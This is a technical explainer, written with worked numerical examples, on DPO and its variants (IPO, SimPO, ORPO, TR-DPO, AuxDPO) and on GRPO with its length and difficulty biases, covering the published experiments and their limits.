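Suppose a rater prefers B to A, and β is 0.1. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are 0 and the coefficient is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 on B and −0.05 on A. By the time the policy assigns probabilities of 0.33, 0.54 and 0.13 to A, B and C, B's odds against A have nearly tripled. B's implicit reward is now 0.1 higher than A's, so the coefficient is 0.1 × σ(−0.1) = 0.0475, only 5 per cent smaller than at the start.

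Raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model choose B 73 per cent of the time and A 27 per cent when B's reward is higher by 1. The gradients from pairs where B won and pairs where A won oppose each other, and they balance when the implicit rewards also differ by 1. For β = 0.1, B's odds against A are then e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times what they were under the reference model. This agrees with the KL-regularised optimum for this β, where B's probability is 0.9999.

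Log-ratios add up over tokens, so a suitable β depends on response length. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2026) uses values between 0.001 and 0.1 for long mathematical solutions, where 0.1 to 0.2 is more usual. Suppose two responses have 1,000 tokens each, and the preferred one's log-ratio is higher by an average of 0.05 per token. The total difference is then 50. With β = 0.1, the pair's gradient weight is σ(−5), which is below 1 per cent, so the pair has almost no further effect on the policy. With β = 0.01, the weight is 38 per cent.

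Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising the log-probability of preferred responses and lowering that of rejected ones without the shrinking factor. Because a log-probability has no lower limit, this method can keep lowering it for rejected responses indefinitely. The resulting model's summaries of Reddit posts consisted mostly of the word "when".

### The founding experiments

Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on film reviews. GPT-2-large continued the opening words of a review, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward for positive text. The classifier compared four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, giving six pairs per opening. Because the true reward was known, the team could plot how much each method achieved at a given KL divergence from the reference model. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO throughout, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores.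 PPO then had better information than DPO, so its lower reward must have come from the optimisation, not a faulty reward model.

For summaries of Reddit posts, the team trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 judged each summary against one written by a person. DPO's summaries won 61 per cent of the time and PPO's 57 per cent, both at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable next token. PPO's win rate fell much faster at higher temperatures. On news articles, which neither policy had seen in training, DPO won 36 per cent of the time and PPO 26 per cent.

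The team checked GPT-4 against human raters, who preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 per cent of the time. GPT-4's preference depended on the prompt. It chose DPO 47 per cent of the time when asked only which summary better covered the important points, and 54 per cent when the prompt also asked for conciseness. The team used the second prompt because it matched the human raters better. Since the change in wording reversed the winner, the gap between 61 and 57 per cent seems weak evidence, and the human comparison is better.

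The last test used 170,000 conversations from Anthropic, each with a preferred and a rejected final reply. No supervised fine-tuned model was available, so the team made a reference model by training Pythia-2.8B on the preferred replies. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the dataset's preferred replies. It did about as well as or better than sampling 128 replies and keeping the one with the highest reward-model score. The comparison with PPO is weak because the team used this best-of-128 method as a substitute for PPO, after failing to find a prompt or temperature at which a publicly available PPO model did better than the base Pythia model.

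The original DPO experiments used a β of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries, with almost no tuning, so the results may understate how well DPO performs. The largest model tested had 6 billion parameters. Later comparisons of DPO and PPO on the same data are better evidence of which method works better.

### When the assumptions fail

DPO is equivalent to RLHF if the raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the pairs cover the responses that matter, and the network can represent the optimal policy π*.

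Bradley–Terry assumes that raters sometimes choose the worse response. If every rater prefers B to A, no finite difference in reward fits the data. The DPO loss then keeps falling as A's probability goes to zero, whatever the value of β, and the reference model no longer limits how far the policy moves. This matters in practice because many datasets have only one label per pair. Short training runs and small learning rates limit the effect. A variant called IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared error that is smallest at a fixed difference between the two log-ratios, so the loss stops falling once training reaches that difference.

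If no single set of rewards explains the preferences, DPO's result also depends on how the developers picked the pairs. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) analyses the minimum of the loss without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. It finds that the distributions of preferred and rejected responses determine DPO's implicit reward, and that DPO and RLHF may produce very different policies.

Even with perfect raters, DPO can go wrong when the dataset leaves out some responses. Suppose the dataset compares only A and B, with β = 1. The optimum, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.33, 0.54 and 0.13, minimises the loss. So does any other policy with the same ratio of B to A, including one that gives A about 0.4 per cent, B about 0.6 per cent and C 99 per cent. PPO's KL penalty would be large for that policy, because PPO samples from the policy and would keep drawing C. The DPO loss contains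 no term for C. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also notes that DPO has no preference signal for responses missing from the data. Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling the pairs from the reference model. If the dataset came from elsewhere, they recommend first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred responses to bring it closer to the data.

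*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) examines the remaining assumption, that the network can represent the optimal policy. A language model has far fewer weights than there are possible prompts and responses, so it can't set every probability independently. When it can't represent the optimal policy, DPO finds the closest implicit reward it can express, giving more weight to the kinds of pairs that occur most often.

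Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where each response has a probability of one third and the expected reward is 2. Raising θ makes the first response more probable and the second, which has the highest reward, less probable.

Suppose nearly all the pairs compare the first response with the third. The first is better by 1, and with β = 1, only θ = 1 fits that difference.

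| | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Reward 1 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, θ = 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| Mostly first against third, θ = 1 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| Mostly first against second, θ = −0.5 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.20 |

DPO has made the best response the least likely and lowered the expected reward, even with labels that follow Bradley–Terry exactly, unlimited pairs and a reference model that covers every response. When most comparisons are between the first and second responses, DPO moves θ in the right direction. RLHF with an accurate reward model would also lower θ, because it measures the policy's expected reward directly.

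As a remedy, Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds a trainable number to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. These numbers can account for reward differences that the network cannot express. A penalty stops them from accounting for the differences that should change the policy.

The team trained Llama 3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of questions from many academic subjects. Accuracy rose from 25.4 per cent to 27.1 with DPO and to 39.3 with AuxDPO. The difference is large, but it doesn't show that misspecification was the only cause. The proof that AuxDPO recovers the RLHF solution applies to large β, where the policy stays near the reference model, but developers often choose a small β.

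### Why the preferred response can become less likely

The loss depends on the difference between two implicit rewards, so it can improve while both responses lose probability, provided the rejected one loses more. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They measured it in a simple setting where each prompt contained a statement and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

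| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

The third row is harmless because the probability went to tokens with the same meaning. In the other rows, some of it went to the opposite answer.

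This can't happen in the three-answer example if each answer has its own independent logit. A pair that prefers B to A raises B's logit and lowers A's by the same amount, so B's probability always goes up. In a network, a token's logit is the inner product of the token's vector with a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. All tokens share that hidden state, and DPO moves it in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's.

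Suppose the vectors differ along just one axis, agreement, with Yes at +1, No at −1 and Never at −2. No minus Never is +1, so training the model to prefer No to Never pushes the hidden state towards agreement. Moving it one unit changes the logits by +1 for Yes, −1 for No and −2 for Never. If the probabilities started at 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, they are now 0.46, 0.53 and 0.01. No has become more likely relative to Never, as the loss requires, but its own probability has fallen, and the probability it lost has gone to Yes.

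For longer responses, the overlap between hidden states matters too. Razin and colleagues measure this overlap by summing the hidden states over each response, taking the inner product of the two sums, and subtracting the squared length of the preferred response's sum. A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. They trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The preferred responses gained probability when scores were low and lost it when scores were high, with larger losses at higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict the losses.

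In the *DPO-Shift* (2025) experiments, the average log-probability of both preferred and rejected responses fell on held-out pairs as well.

Displacement may often be harmless, as DPO has improved many general-purpose assistants, but Razin and colleagues found a case where it did harm. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses with refusals marked as preferred. The model already refused most requests, so in over 70 per cent of the pairs both responses were refusals. DPO lowered the probability of both, and the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. The rate on test prompts fell by a similar amount. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest similarity scores (adjusted for length) raised the refusal rate instead. Adding a supervised term for the preferred responses also raised it, but by less.

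### Losses without a reference model

In DPO's gradient, the reference model affects only the size of the coefficient on each pair. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Pre-DPO* as a way to weight the data, because a pair counts for more if the reference model favours the preferred response more strongly than the policy does. This raises the question of whether DPO needs the reference model at all.

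Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replace the implicit reward with the average log-probability per token:

loss = −log σ( (β / |y_w|) log π_θ(y_w | x) − (β / |y_l|) log π_θ(y_l | x) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response, and γ is the margin by which the preferred response should score higher than the other. Typical values are 2 to 2.5 for β and 0.5 to 1.5 for γ.

SimPO requires the preferred response to be more probable per token than the rejected one, whereas DPO only requires it to have gained on the rejected one relative to the reference model. If training moves A from 0.50 to 0.42 and B from 0.30 to 0.38, DPO's implicit reward already ranks B first, but the policy still answers A more often. In a model that Meng and colleagues trained with DPO, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. Because B is initially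 less probable than A, the pair that prefers B to A starts with a factor of 0.91 in its coefficient under SimPO with β = 2.5 and γ = 1, compared with 0.50 under DPO.

On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own. After a correction for the judge's bias toward long answers, the Mistral-7B base model won 21.5 per cent of comparisons when trained with SimPO and 15.1 per cent when trained with DPO. The instruction-tuned Mistral won 32.1 per cent with SimPO and 26.8 per cent with DPO. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers from 1 to 10, SimPO and DPO tied for both starting models.

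These results don't isolate the effect of dropping the reference model, because SimPO also adds length normalisation and a margin. Pan and colleagues found that SimPO clearly beat DPO on the original UltraFeedback pairs, but did slightly worse than DPO on pairs sampled from the model being trained, where the two responses were closer in length. They suspect that length normalisation explains much of SimPO's advantage. The evidence is mixed, because Meng and colleagues also sampled pairs from the instruction-tuned Mistral, and SimPO still beat DPO.

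*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that dropping the reference model saves 70 to 140 gigabytes of memory for a policy with 70 billion parameters. DPO can save most of that memory too by computing the reference log-probabilities in advance. Without a reference model, nothing in the loss keeps the policy close to its starting point. Meng and colleagues rely on small learning rates and varied data instead, and report that the KL divergence stayed low. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) cites other work in which policies without this constraint degenerated and assigned extreme probabilities.

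Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, drop the separate supervised stage as well. They had noticed that fine-tuning on preferred responses alone made rejected responses more probable too, since both are in the same general style. ORPO therefore adds a penalty to the supervised loss:

loss = supervised loss − λ log σ( log( odds(y_w) / odds(y_l) ) )

The odds are P / (1 − P), where P is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. The supervised term always pushes up the probability of the preferred response, which works against likelihood displacement. The main runs used λ between 0.1 and 0.25.

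The small model Phi-2 reached 71.8 per cent on the first version of AlpacaEval with ORPO and 50.6 per cent with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. That DPO baseline was probably poor. The same procedure on Llama-2 produced text that Hong and colleagues couldn't evaluate, and when Meng and colleagues tuned each method, ORPO scored slightly below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with both Mistral models.

### Changing the reference model during training

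As the gap between the implicit rewards grows, DPO's coefficient approaches zero and learning slows. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) proposes moving the reference model along with the policy, a method called TR-DPO. A hard update copies the policy's weights into the reference model after a fixed number of steps. A soft update blends them:

reference weights ← α × policy weights + (1 − α) × reference weights

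A hard update, which copies the policy into the reference model, resets every implicit reward to 0 and every coefficient to β/2. In the example with β = 0.1, copying the policy when its probabilities reach 0.33, 0.54 and 0.13 raises the coefficient for B over A from 0.0475 back to 0.05.

The copy also removes the charge for all earlier movement. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) resets the reference model after each stage of training for a model that reads images and text. If each stage reaches its optimum, the final policy is proportional to

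π_0(y | x) · exp( (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_N) / β )

where π_0 is the original reference model and r_1 to r_N are the rewards of the N stages. If the reward is the same in every stage, this amounts to a single stage with β divided by N. Two stages with β = 1 take B from 0.30 to 0.54 and then to 0.76, which is the optimum for β = 0.5. Frequent updates can therefore remove most of the protection that the reference model was there to provide. In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025), which applies DPO to image generators, an example run replaced the reference model every 32 steps. The reference model itself drifted and began to lose its ability to generate good images, and the policy then degenerated too. The proposed remedy is to regularise the reference model so that it keeps its original abilities while it moves.

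A trainer can use several fixed reference models instead of one that changes during training. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes a loss that is a weighted average of the DPO losses against each reference model.

Pan and colleagues change the reference model only once. They train a policy with DPO or SimPO, then use it as the reference model while training the original supervised model on the same pairs. In an ordinary DPO run, every pair starts with a factor of 0.5. In the second run, pairs that the first policy learned well start above 0.5 and pairs that it got wrong start below, so training concentrates on preferences the model was able to learn.

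For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, this raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score from 36.3 to 39.3 per cent. Two passes of ordinary DPO, which take the same compute, gave 35.2 per cent. The average gain over four starting models was 2.5 points. However, on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical prompts, one base model's score fell from 33.1 to 32.6.

Using a trained reference model also changes the optimal policy. By the formula for π*, it becomes the first run's policy reweighted by exp(r/β), the same target as in a second stage after a hard update. Some of the gain could therefore come from a looser tie to the original supervised model. Pan and colleagues partly controlled for this by searching for the best β for each method. However, the best β for ordinary DPO was the lowest value they tried, 0.005, for both base models, so an even smaller β might have closed some of the gap.

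## DeepSeekMath: GRPO replaces the value model with a group average

GRPO keeps PPO's cycle of sampling, scoring and updating, but computes advantages using a group average instead of a value model. Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as the last training stage of a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. They had first continued pretraining a DeepSeek code model on data that was over half mathematical web pages, then applied supervised fine-tuning with worked solutions.

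DeepSeekMath gives two reasons for dropping the value model. It is usually about as large as the policy and has to be trained alongside it, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train well, because the reward model usually scores only the last token, while the value model has to make accurate predictions at every token. Lambert adds that researchers haven't settled on good practice for turning a language model into a value model.

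GRPO instead samples a group of responses to each question and uses their average reward as the baseline. This suits a reward model trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, because the zero point of its scores is arbitrary and subtracting the group's average cancels it.

Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, estimate that removing the value model roughly halves the memory and computation needed for training. GRPO offsets part of this reduction by sampling more responses per prompt. InstructGPT generated one response per prompt in each batch, while DeepSeekMath generated 64.

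### The group advantage

For a group of G responses with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of response i is

Â_i = ( r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G) ) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Every token in the response gets this same advantage. If a 500-token solution fails because of one wrong sign, GRPO pushes down all 500 tokens equally, whereas an accurate value model would put most of the blame on the sign. GRPO relies on numbers to sort this out: steps that appear equally often in good and bad solutions get positive and negative coefficients that cancel on average.

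In the three-answer example, suppose the policy samples the group B, A, A, C. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. B's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each of the other responses gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (Some software divides by G − 1 for the standard deviation, which gives +1.5 and −0.5.) *NFT* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives a general formula for rewards of 0 and 1. If a share p of the group is correct, the advantage is √((1 − p)/p) for a correct response and −√(p/(1 − p)) for an incorrect one. Here p = 0.25, which gives √3 ≈ 1.73 and −√(1/3) ≈ −0.58.

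The group's mean is a rough estimate of the true value, which is 0.30 here. With four samples, the mean can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. About 24 per cent of groups contain no B, so all their advantages are zero and they contribute nothing. PPO with an accurate value model would still give each A and C in those groups an advantage of −0.3.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the reward. If B earned 10 instead of 1, the mean would be 2.5 and the standard deviation 4.33, but B's advantage would still be +1.73. This makes β easier to set. In PPO the KL penalty is part of the reward, so doubling the reward model's scores has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β. GRPO applies the penalty separately, after normalising the scores.

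The same division can also magnify noise. If a reward model gives four wrong solutions scores of 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the first again gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, although the difference in score may mean nothing. A verifier that gives all four a 0 avoids this, but then their advantages are also 0 and the group has no effect.

### Rewards for each step

Shao and colleagues also tried process supervision, in which the reward model scores every step of a solution. They normalise each score using the mean and standard deviation of all step scores in the group. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps.

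Suppose a group has two solutions of two steps each. The steps score 0.9 and 0.9 in the first solution, and 0.9 and 0.1 in the second. The four scores have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.346.

| | Normalised score, step 1 | Normalised score, step 2 | Advantage, step 1 | Advantage, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First solution | +0.58 | +0.58 | +1.15 | +0.58 |
| Second solution | +0.58 | −1.73 | −1.15 | −1.73 |

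The second solution's good first step still gets a negative advantage because of what followed it, but one closer to zero than the bad step's. The sum, and therefore the update, also depends on how a solution is divided into steps. The opening tokens of a solution split into ten above-average steps get a larger advantage than those of a solution split into two such steps.

### The objective and its coefficient

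GRPO maximises, averaged over questions and over the responses in each group,

(1/|y_i|) Σ_t [ min( ρ_{i,t} Â_{i,t} , clip(ρ_{i,t}, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_{i,t} ) − β D_{i,t} ]

where |y_i| is the number of tokens in the response. The ratio ρ and the clipping are the same as in PPO. The last term measures the distance from the reference model at each token:

D = π_ref / π_θ − log( π_ref / π_θ ) − 1

Here π_ref and π_θ are the probabilities that the reference model and the policy give the sampled token. GRPO puts the KL penalty in the objective instead of subtracting it from the reward, so the advantage stays a simple function of the scores.

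D is never negative, and its average over the policy's samples is the KL divergence. For the policy (0.33, 0.54, 0.13), D is 0.10 for A and C and 0.14 for B. Its average is 0.12, which matches the divergence in the earlier table. The plain log-ratio has the same average but is −0.42 for A and C and +0.58 for B, so its estimates from a few samples are noisier.

If the trainer takes one gradient step per batch, ρ is 1, and differentiating the objective gives each token the coefficient

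Â + β ( π_ref / π_θ − 1 )

The second part is positive for tokens that are less probable under the current policy than under the reference model, and negative for tokens that are more probable. Suppose the policy has reached (0.33, 0.54, 0.13), β is 0.04, and the next group is again B, A, A, C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability / policy probability | 1.52 | 0.56 | 1.52 |
| KL part of the coefficient | +0.021 | −0.018 | +0.021 |
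| Advantage | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Coefficient | −0.56 | +1.71 | −0.56 |

The KL part is tiny beside the advantage. If all four samples were B, the advantages would be zero and only the −0.018 would remain, nudging the policy back towards the reference model. However probable a token becomes, its KL part can't go below −β, here −0.04. There is no such limit in the other direction, so a token that the reference model favours and the policy has almost abandoned gets a strong upward push if the policy samples it. (The average of this term is not the exact gradient of the KL divergence, a bias that later experiments examined.)

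### Three schedules in one algorithm

The pseudocode in *DeepSeekMath* has three nested loops, which show when each model changes.

| Loop | What happens | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Outer iteration | copy the policy into the reference model, run many batches, then retrain the reward model | reference model and reward model |
| Batch | copy the policy into the old policy, sample and score a group for each question | old policy |
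| Gradient step | maximise the objective on the stored responses | policy |

Shao and colleagues retrain the reward model because it was trained on an earlier policy's responses and may score the current policy's responses less accurately. In each outer iteration, they build new training data from the policy's recent samples and mix in 10 per cent of older data. With a single outer iteration, the reference and reward models stay frozen, as in InstructGPT.

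DeepSeekMath tested two rounds of this on the 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy improved in both rounds, mostly in the first. As with the resets in DPO, a second round also lets the policy move further from the original supervised model. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of a fresher reward model from that of a weaker KL constraint.

### The training run and its results

The GRPO run used about 144,000 questions related to the benchmarks GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). All of the questions came from the supervised fine-tuning data, so the model had already trained on worked solutions to them. The policy's learning rate was 0.000001, β was 0.04, and responses could be up to 1,024 tokens long. The batch size was also 1,024, which means 16 questions per batch if it counts responses.

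A reward model supplied the scores, although a program could have checked the final answers. Shao and colleagues trained the reward model from their 7-billion-parameter base model on labels derived from answer checks. DeepSeek-R1 later used such checks directly as the reward on a much larger scale.

DeepSeekMath took a single gradient step on each batch, so the importance ratio was always 1 and clipping had no effect. The training was in effect a plain policy gradient with normalised advantages and a KL term. Its results are therefore not evidence for or against the clipped objective, which only matters in runs that take several steps per batch, such as DeepSeek-V3.2's.

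| Test | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.9% | 88.2% |
| MATH | 46.8% | 51.7% |
| MGSM-zh (grade-school problems in Chinese) | 73.2% | 79.6% |
| CMATH (Chinese elementary-school problems) | 84.6% | 88.8% |

Scores on the Chinese tests improved about as much as those on the English ones, although the questions used for GRPO were in English. The MATH score was close to GPT-4's 52.9 per cent at the time.

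To find out what had changed in the model, Shao and colleagues sampled K responses per question and measured accuracy in two ways. Maj@K checks whether the most common final answer is right, and Pass@K counts a question as solved if any of the K responses is right. GRPO raised Maj@K on both GSM8K and MATH but not Pass@K. They conclude that GRPO made the model more reliable on questions that the supervised model could already solve in some of its attempts, and suspect that the familiar training questions and simple sampling method partly explain why it gained no new abilities. This fits the formula for the KL-regularised optimum, which reweights the reference model's responses and can't do much for a solution that the reference model almost never writes.

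### One table for six methods

*DeepSeekMath* also compares training methods by where their responses come from, what supplies the reward and what coefficient multiplies ∇log π_θ. Two of the methods it compares are forms of rejection sampling, in which the trainer samples responses, discards those with wrong answers and fine-tunes on the rest. The offline form samples all its responses from the supervised model at the start, while the online form samples from the current policy.

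| Method | Source of responses | Reward | Gradient coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | supervised dataset | none; people chose the data | 1 |
| Rejection sampling, offline | supervised model | answer check | 1 if correct, 0 if not |
| Rejection sampling, online | current policy | answer check | 1 if correct, 0 if not |
| DPO | pairs from the supervised model | answer check or human preference | σ(r̂_l − r̂_w) for the preferred response, and its negative for the rejected one |
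| PPO | current policy | reward model | Â_t, from the value model |
| GRPO | groups from the current policy | reward model | Â_{i,t} + β(π_ref/π_θ − 1) |

The PPO and GRPO entries assume one gradient step per batch. PPO's KL penalty doesn't appear separately because it is already inside the advantage.

The DPO entry differs from the original method. The appendix to *DeepSeekMath* omits a factor of β that appears in Rafailov and colleagues' gradient and would also result from fully differentiating the appendix's own DPO objective. With β = 0.1, the listed coefficient is ten times too large to compare with the others in the table. The appendix also averages the token log-ratios in each response, whereas the original method sums them, and its final formula for the coefficient compares single tokens instead of whole responses.

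Averaging changes the method. For the earlier pair of 1,000-token responses with β = 0.1, the factor σ is below 0.01 in the original DPO but still 0.499 with averaging. According to Yan and colleagues, who keep the β, DPO's gradient combines weighted supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response with a negative-reward policy gradient on the rejected one when the rejected responses come from the current policy.

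Shao and colleagues used the comparison to design experiments on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Online rejection sampling performed about as well as offline rejection sampling early in training and clearly better later, once the policy's responses differed from the supervised model's. GRPO performed better than online rejection sampling, and GRPO with a score for each step performed better still.

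DeepSeekMath attributes GRPO's lead over rejection sampling to coefficients that vary with the reward and can be negative. But GRPO also used a reward model in this comparison, while rejection sampling used answer checks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the coefficients. Chen and colleagues provide better evidence for the role of negative coefficients. Their method, negative-aware fine-tuning, adds a term for incorrect answers to online rejection sampling. It matched or beat GRPO on Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and they prove that its gradient equals GRPO's when every batch gets one gradient step. They conclude that most of the gap between rejection sampling and reinforcement learning came from discarding wrong answers.

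DeepSeekMath does not compare GRPO with PPO on the same data. Its results show that a group average works well enough to improve a strong model, but not how much accuracy, if any, GRPO loses by dropping the value model.

### Length bias and three ways to average

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the factor 1/|y_i| in the objective biases training towards long wrong answers. Suppose two wrong solutions both have an advantage of −0.58, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. Dividing by length gives each token of the short solution −0.0058 and each token of the long one −0.00058, so the long solution is pushed down a tenth as much per token. Among correct solutions with equal advantages, tokens in shorter ones get a larger upward push.

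The policy gradient doesn't include this division by response length, so a token's weight shouldn't shrink as the response gets longer. Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, some of which predate GRPO, although the original PPO objective doesn't have it. They suspect that it came from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division only changes the scale.

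Software can average token losses in three ways. Lambert illustrates them with two responses, one 4 tokens long and the other 7, each with an advantage of 2.

| Averaging | Used in | Gradient per token, 4-token response | Gradient per token, 7-token response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within each response, then across responses | GRPO | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Across all tokens in the batch | DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO | 0.18 | 0.18 |
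| Sum over tokens, divided by a fixed maximum length (here 7) | Dr. GRPO | 0.14 | 0.14 |

DAPO and Dr. GRPO both give every token in a batch the same weight. In DAPO that weight depends on the total length of the responses in the batch, while Dr. GRPO's fixed divisor keeps it constant throughout the run. Lambert warns that the balance between short and long responses can reverse if the trainer splits a batch into smaller pieces and adds up their gradients.

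Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", is Liu and colleagues' corrected version of GRPO, which removes the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. They compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using MATH questions, a reward of 1 for a correct answer and no KL penalty. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even as the reward levelled off. Under Dr. GRPO, they stopped growing, and wrong answers on the test sets were much shorter, with no loss of accuracy. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same difference in length. Because both divisions were removed together, these runs don't isolate the effect of dividing by length, but the standard deviation has no obvious connection to length.

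*RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a supervised method produced longer outputs when trained on both correct and incorrect responses than when trained only on correct ones, which suggests that the incorrect responses drive the growth in length.

It is less clear how much this bias contributes to the long reasoning in deployed models. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO directly from a base model, and its responses grew steadily longer during training. Liu and colleagues suggest that the bias contributed to this growth, but their measurements on 500 MATH questions give only limited support. Correct responses averaged 621 characters in the base model and 4,965 in R1-Zero, while incorrect ones went from 1,039 to 8,206. Both grew about eightfold, whereas the bias should lengthen incorrect responses more. The comparison is imperfect because R1-Zero gets fewer questions wrong, and the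 ones it still misses are probably harder and need longer solutions.

The correction may also matter little for some questions about accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only correct samples with training on only incorrect ones, and found the same performance trends with GRPO and with the version without the length bias.

### Difficulty bias and rare successes

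Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work this out exactly for rewards of 0 and 1 when the trainer takes one step per batch. If k of the G responses are correct, the standard deviation is

s = √( k(G − k) ) / G

and the GRPO update for that question is s times the difference between two averages: the mean ∇log π_θ over the correct responses and the mean over the incorrect ones. In Dr. GRPO the multiplier is s². (Their analysis leaves out clipping, the KL term and the division by length.)

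If four of the eight responses in a group are correct, s is 0.50 and s² is 0.25. If only one is correct, s is 0.33 and s² is 0.11. GRPO therefore gives a hard question with one correct response two thirds of the weight of a question with four, and Dr. GRPO gives it less than half. An easy question with seven correct responses gets the same weights as the hard one.

Even with this bias, evenly split questions have the most influence under GRPO, though their lead is smaller than it would be under the unmodified policy gradient. In a group with one success among eight responses, the success has an advantage of +2.65 and the seven failures get −0.38 each. The average size of the advantages is 0.66, compared with 1 in an even group. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, gives the usual description of the bias, which is that very easy and very hard prompts get larger advantages than evenly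 split ones. This can mislead, because it is true only of the rare response in such a group.

The division also changes what training maximises. With large groups, Dr. GRPO maximises the average success probability p, while GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p. The slope of that function is 2 at p = 0.5 and 4.6 at p = 0.05, so an improvement from 5 to 6 per cent counts for more than twice as much as one from 50 to 51. On Big-Math, a dataset of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that the division raises the share of the total gradient from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9 to 24.7 per cent.

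Liu and colleagues treat this as an error to remove. Lambert points out that the model may need to learn most from a hard question with one correct response among many failures, and Dr. GRPO gives such a question less weight. Bay and Yearick support him with a simulation of 6,000 artificial prompts, each with a single adjustable success probability, in which GRPO improved the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. In a real network, though, all questions share the same parameters, so learning from easier questions can help with hard ones. GRPO also gives the same extra weight to rare failures on questions that the model nearly always solves, so a developer cannot use it to favour only rare successes.

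Group size matters here too, because a question contributes only if its group contains both right and wrong answers. For a question that the policy solves 5 per cent of the time, 66 per cent of groups of eight contain no correct answer. With DeepSeekMath's groups of 64, the figure is under 4 per cent. DAPO discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples more questions to replace them. According to Yan and colleagues, this repeated sampling can triple the computation on average.

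### The leave-one-out baseline

The group mean has a small theoretical flaw as a baseline, because it includes the response's own reward. An older method called REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, or RLOO, avoids this by comparing each response with the average of the others:

A_i = r_i − (1/(G − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} r_j

In the group B, A, A, C, the average reward of the other three responses is 0 for B and 1/3 for each A and for C. The table compares the methods on this group at the start of training. Its last column shows the average contribution to the slope on B's logit. The exact expected value is 0.21.

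| Method | Advantage of B | Advantage of A and C | Slope on B's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
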